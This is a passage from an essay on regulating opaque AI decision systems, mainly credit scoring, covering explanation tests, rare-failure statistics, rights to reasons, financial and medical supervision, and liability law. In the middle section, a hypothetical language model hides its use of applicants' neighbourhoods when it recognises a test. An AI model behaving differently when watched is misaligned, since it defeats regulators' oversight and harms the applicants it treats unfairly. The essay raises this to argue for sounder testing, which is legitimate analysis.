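An inspector can avoid this problem by creating the mistakes herself. She could submit 200 test applications, each containing an error such as a stranger's debt, and have someone appeal using only the refusal letter and the rights that real applicants have. If 150 appeals lead to a correction, the process corrects 75% of such errors. She could also give half of the test applicants a fuller explanation to measure whether explanations help people get mistakes corrected, which supporters of the duty to explain usually assume.

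A regulator could also measure understanding. It could show 400 people a refused application, give half of them the explanation too, and ask everyone to predict the model's decisions on 20 new applications, ten of which the model approves. Someone who guesses will get about ten right. If people without the explanation average 11 and people with it average 15, the second group has learned something about the model from the explanation.

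Günther and colleagues applied a different standard by asking whether an explanation rules out any behaviour with certainty. An explanation that rules out nothing with certainty could still help people predict what a typical model will do, because typical models treat similar applicants alike.

False explanations can also pass the test. Suppose the model relies on postcodes, but the letter gives low income as the reason. If most people in poor districts have low incomes, readers who look only at income will still predict most decisions correctly. The regulator therefore has to include enough high earners from poor districts and low earners from rich ones in the test. Even perfect predictions would not show that the lender had a good reason for its decisions.

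### Rare failures and recognised tests

Some failures are so serious that a regulator would want them to happen less than once in 10,000 decisions. If a model fails with probability p and the trials are independent, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below p, the regulator needs enough trials to make such a clean run unlikely:

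$$(1-p)^n\le 0.05\quad\Longrightarrow\quad n\ge\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}\approx\frac{3}{p}$$

For a rate of 1 in 10,000, this means about 30,000 trials without a failure, the same figure as for nuclear reactors. If one failure occurs, the number rises to about 47,400. A lender with 1,000 applications a month would need two and a half years to collect 30,000, and would have to start again if the vendor replaced the model. Testing 30,000 variations of the same application would be quicker, but would mostly test the same part of the model's behaviour.

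This limit matters less for ordinary lending errors because they are fairly common. A regulator can be 95% confident that a failure rate is below 5% after 59 trials without a failure, as long as it knows the right answer in each trial. The limit matters most for uses such as emergency calls, where even a rare failure can kill someone.

Running many trials doesn't help if the model behaves differently in tests. A scoring model will do this only if a developer builds it to, as Volkswagen did with its cars. Language models can often tell a test from real use, perhaps because a file contains an invented name or unusually tidy figures. Suppose a model ignores applicants' neighbourhoods whenever it recognises a test, but in real use refuses 2% of applicants because of where they live. After 30,000 clean trials, the regulator would be wrongly confident that the model ignores neighbourhoods. It would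 do better to take real applications, change one fact in each and run them through the lender's normal system. Explanations have the same weakness, since a model that recognises a test may also give a more honest account of its reasons.

### Whether applicants have a right to reasons

Even with perfect measurements, a results-based rule would leave some people without recourse or an explanation. Suppose the law lets a lender decide wrongly about up to 5% of applicants, and the lender is wrong about 3%. An applicant among the 3% has no complaint under the rule because the lender complied. The rule also gives an applicant who was correctly refused no way to find out what she would need to change to be approved.

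The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh argued in 2022 that people have a right to explanation. As Huang and Grote describe her view, the right rests on "informed self-advocacy", and the ability to contest decisions is central to it. On this view, people need to know how institutions make decisions so that they can protect their own interests. The refused applicant needs this knowledge to plan her next application and to object to the last decision, and good average results do not provide it.

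Huang and Grote distinguish a model's reliability from the correctness of a single decision. Experts can establish reliability from the model's track record without understanding how it works. But an applicant who wants the lender to reverse a refusal needs information about her own case, and she usually has to find the error herself. A results-based rule measures reliability well but can leave her without that information.

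Some critics of Vredenburgh, whom Huang and Grote call institutional critics, object that she demands more transparency of algorithms than anyone expects of service industries, public policy or even science. This objection is weak against a duty to give the main reasons for refusing credit, because US law has imposed that duty on human lenders since the 1970s. It is stronger against a demand for a full account of a neural network, since nobody asks for a full account of a loan officer's brain.

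Others doubt that explanations can do what Vredenburgh wants. An explanation may miss the factor that made the difference, or require statistical knowledge that most applicants lack. If so, the right to an explanation gives applicants very little in practice. This will vary by explanation, and a regulator could check with the prediction and appeal tests. So even people who defend explanations on principle have a reason to measure their results. A third group accepts that people have the right but thinks self-advocacy alone cannot support it, an objection that would not change what lenders owe.

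Another reply concerns cost. *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability* (Beaudouin, Bloch and colleagues, 2020) argues that explanations are socially useful only when their total benefits exceed their costs. Someone who believes applicants have a right to reasons will not accept that an applicant loses it whenever her explanation costs slightly more than it is worth to society. But that right cannot be unlimited either. At €2 per refusal, reasons for 4,000 applicants would cost €8,000. In the emergency-call example, requiring a full explanation could cause 15 in every 100 cardiac arrests to go unrecognised, and those patients have a claim to good care.

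The argument from rights therefore supports a minimum requirement that lenders, even those with excellent results, give applicants true, specific reasons they can use. It does not support a right to know everything a model computed, because most of that would not help an applicant plan or object.

### How financial supervisors treat opaque models

Financial supervisors already combine demands for explanation with other controls. Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues propose doing the same with AI in *Managing explanations* (2025), published by the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks. They note that supervisors usually apply stricter requirements to riskier models. Since opacity can raise a model's risk rating, the models that are hardest to explain can face the strictest explanation requirements.

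They suggest letting a bank or insurer use a complex model that falls somewhat short of explainability standards if it performs "unambiguously and significantly better" than simpler ones. The firm would have to accept safeguards, such as frequent stability tests, human oversight and automatic shutoffs for extreme situations. For uses that could seriously harm customers or the firm itself, it would also have to be ready to quickly stop using the model.

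This exception resembles the one for tasks where no explainable model performs as well, but the proposal sets no figure for "significantly". In the earlier example, an ensemble approved 6,000 applicants and a scorecard 5,800 at the same default rate. A supervisor could reasonably judge that 3.4% difference significant or not. Lenders also measure performance mostly on people they approved, so the model that performs better on that group might be worse at assessing the people both models refuse.

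Pérez-Cruz and colleagues also consider the models that banks use to calculate how much capital they must hold against losses. The international Basel III rules already limit how far a bank's own models can reduce this amount, using an output floor set at 72.5% of the result of a standard calculation. If the standard calculation gives €100 million, the bank must hold at least €72.5 million, even if its own model gives a lower figure. The BIS paper suggests a stricter floor for complex AI models. At 85%, for example, the minimum would be €85 million. This would limit the damage from a model's errors without requiring the supervisor to understand the model.

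A lender could give applicants a similar floor by approving everyone who passes a published scorecard and using its opaque model only to approve additional people. A refused applicant would know how many points she needed, and reaching that total would guarantee approval as long as the scorecard stayed the same. She still would not know why the opaque model turned her down. In return for offering this guarantee, the lender would have to lend to some people whom its better model rates as too risky. If there were 300 of them and 20% defaulted, the lender would have 60 defaults it could have avoided.

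Canada relies more on firms' own management. *Guideline E-23*, from the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), takes effect on 1 May 2027 for federally regulated banks, insurers and other financial institutions. These institutions must rate each model's risk and set explainability requirements, which may vary with the model's purpose, autonomy and possible impact on customers. Reviewers independent of the developers then assess whether the model is explainable enough for its intended use.

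An institution can still approve a model with known weaknesses if it has other safeguards or if the "model stakeholder group" justifies using it. That group can include the model's developers and users, who may want the model approved. OSFI also defines model risk mainly as financial harm to the institution, including through damage to its reputation. Mistaken refusals can harm applicants without costing the bank much, so a bank could manage its own risk well and still give those refusals little attention.

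The guideline is stricter about vendors. In its published replies to comments, OSFI declined to make an exception for third-party black-box models or for vendors that refuse to share documentation. It also rejected a grace period for checking vendors' updates after deployment, although institutions may allow limited uses of a model before they finish validating it. According to Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, the United Arab Emirates' central bank treats a vendor's model as unfit for purpose if the firm using it does not fully understand it, whereas US guidance lets banks rely more on comparisons and on tests with changed inputs. The UAE's rule protects against blind reliance on vendors, but read strictly it would exclude most large neural networks, because even their developers do not fully understand them.

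### Medical software that doctors can check

In the US, makers of medical software can avoid having it regulated as a medical device if they let doctors check the basis for its recommendations. Otherwise, the software remains subject to device rules, which can include clearance or approval before sale. Congress created this exemption in 2016, and the US Food and Drug Administration's non-binding guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), explains how the agency interprets it.

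Software must meet four conditions to qualify. It must not analyse medical images or signals such as heart traces. It must work with medical information such as patient records and clinical guidelines. It must support or make recommendations to health professionals rather than patients. It must also let the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that she does not rely primarily on the software.

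For the last condition, the FDA recommends a plain-language description of the method, the data behind it and the results of validation studies. It also recommends that the program show relevant facts about the patient and flag missing information. These recommendations apply "regardless of the complexity of the software and whether or not it is proprietary". They do not require an account of a neural network's internal computation, though the FDA notes that doctors benefit from seeing how the logic applied to a particular patient.

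The FDA also considers how quickly a doctor must act. It does not intend to enforce device rules against software that predicts a patient's future risk of heart problems from her weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test. The same program remains a regulated device if it predicts a heart problem in the next 24 hours, because the doctor is unlikely to have time to check the basis for the prediction. The FDA also warns that urgency increases automation bias, people's tendency to rely too much on automated suggestions. The National Law Review reports that the 2026 guidance gives urgency more weight in determining whether a doctor can review the basis for a recommendation.

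The exemption is weak because it replaces the regulator's check with the doctor's. Research on human oversight suggests that people often accept bad advice even when it comes with an explanation. The FDA says developers may need usability testing in some cases. A stricter rule would always require this testing and would measure whether doctors reject wrong recommendations. If the software recommended the wrong drug for a test patient and 90 of 100 doctors prescribed it, the chance to review the basis for the recommendation would have prevented the error in at most 10 cases.

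A lender could face a similar choice between giving checkable reasons and submitting its results to independent tests. This option would suit a regulator that cares mainly about reliability. But if a lender chose testing, its applicants would lose the reasons they need to plan and object, so the law would still have to guarantee a minimum explanation.

### Justifying the decision

Górski wants lenders to justify their decisions as well as explain them, and borrows a distinction from the philosophy of science between discovering a result and justifying it. A scientist may get an idea from a dream, but other scientists judge it by the evidence. Likewise, an applicant could judge a loan refusal by the facts of her case and the relevant law and contract terms.

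Górski compares a bank that buys a credit score with a court that consults an expert. A Polish judge is not bound by the expert's opinion and cannot justify a judgment merely by saying that the expert decided. Górski also cites data protection guidelines that ask an organisation to state which categories of data it used, why they are relevant, how it built the profile and how it applied it to the person. A lender can supply much of this without examining the model's internals.

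Such a justification is useful only if it binds the lender. Suppose the lender tells the applicant that it refuses anyone who has missed an instalment in the past year and earns less than €2,500 a month. If it approved other people with the same record and income, she could use their cases to show that this was not its real rule. A lender that publishes all its grounds and applies them consistently is more or less using a scorecard again.

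A separate justification for a decision can even protect an opaque system from scrutiny. Górski notes that US courts accepted the secrecy of COMPAS, a tool for predicting reoffending, when the decision also had a separate justification.

### Rights to evidence

*Beyond Explanation* proposes letting people test a decision before they go to court. Its "counterfactual interrogation rights" would let an applicant ask the model her own "what if" questions, as Huang and Grote also suggest, without seeing its internals. For high-risk uses, a licensed representative might run the tests for her.

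Even a few tests could tell her a lot. If one extra run with a different neighbourhood turns a refusal into an approval, she has direct evidence that the neighbourhood mattered. If the decision changes only once within a €1,000 range of incomes, she could locate that change to within about €1 in ten runs by repeatedly testing the midpoint.

The paper supports its proposal with 168 legal disputes over algorithmic decisions from 2012 to 2025, grouped by how much evidence the challengers obtained:

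| Access to evidence | Succeeded | Failed | Ongoing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 45 | 6 | 1 |
| Partial | 56 | 2 | 30 |
| None | 1 | 10 | 17 |

Challengers with some access won 93% of their resolved cases, compared with 9% for those with none. The six challenges that failed despite full access all concerned online platforms, where Section 230, a US law that shields platforms from liability, defeated the claims regardless of the evidence.

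*Beyond Explanation* does not claim that access caused the successes, and it warns that selection effects almost certainly contribute to the difference. The way the study chose and classified cases is another reason for caution. It included regulators' published enforcement actions, such as consent decrees and settlements above $50,000. These mostly count as successes by definition, and regulators can often demand evidence that individuals cannot. In borderline cases, the study recorded partial access if the challengers could make specific, testable claims about the system, so people with strong cases were more likely to be put in that category. The group without access had only 11 resolved cases, so its true success rate could be as high as about 41%.

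An applicant cannot test a decision without some access to the system, so the case for evidence rights does not depend on these figures. The proposal's main limitation is that individuals have to use it. A refused applicant can test her own file, but she cannot see how the lender treats thousands of others. The study gives the example of a US settlement with iTutorGroup, a company whose hiring software rejected applicants over 55. The equality regulator could prove the pattern because it had results for many applicants.

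### Shifting the burden of proof

The law can also make a firm bear the consequences when nobody can explain its system, as the EU's new Product Liability Directive, (EU) 2024/2853, does for some injuries. The directive counts software, including AI, as a product, and it applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026.

An injured person normally has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused her injury. Under Article 9, once she presents a plausible claim, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If the manufacturer fails to disclose it, Article 10 requires the court to presume that the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if she shows that they are likely but technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove. The manufacturer can try to rebut these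 presumptions.

A patient harmed by a late ambulance could use these rules against the maker of the network that misrated her emergency call. She would not have to explain how the network turned sounds into a rating. The maker could respond with test results showing that the network recognises more cardiac arrests than dispatchers do alone. A court might then decide that the product was safe enough even though it failed in her case. The dispute would largely be about results, and the maker would have to produce evidence that the patient could not get.

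This directive does not help the refused loan applicant, because it covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and loss of data, but not purely financial loss or discrimination. In 2025 the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability that would have made some other claims easier to prove.

An older equality case offers a better model for lending. In *Danfoss* (109/88, 1989), a Danish employer paid individual supplements under a system its staff could not understand, and men earned about 7% more than women on average. The EU Court of Justice held that when a pay system totally lacks transparency, a woman need only show that women earn less on average across a relatively large number of employees. The employer must then prove that its system does not discriminate.

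In credit, this rule would make an opaque model legally riskier without banning it. If one group of applicants were approved less often than others, a lender with a scorecard could point to the factors that produced the gap. A lender with a neural network would have to rerun and test the model to find convincing evidence, or lose the case. That risk would give lenders a financial reason to choose a model they can explain, or to pay for better explanation methods. But applicants would need access to approval figures, and the rule would not help someone refused credit because of a mistyped income.

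The law would also have to stop chance differences from triggering the rule. Even if a lender treats everyone fairly, 20 independent comparisons between groups have a 64% chance of producing at least one gap that is statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Requiring the same gap in two successive years would cut that risk to about 5%, but applicants facing real discrimination would have to wait another year before the burden shifted.
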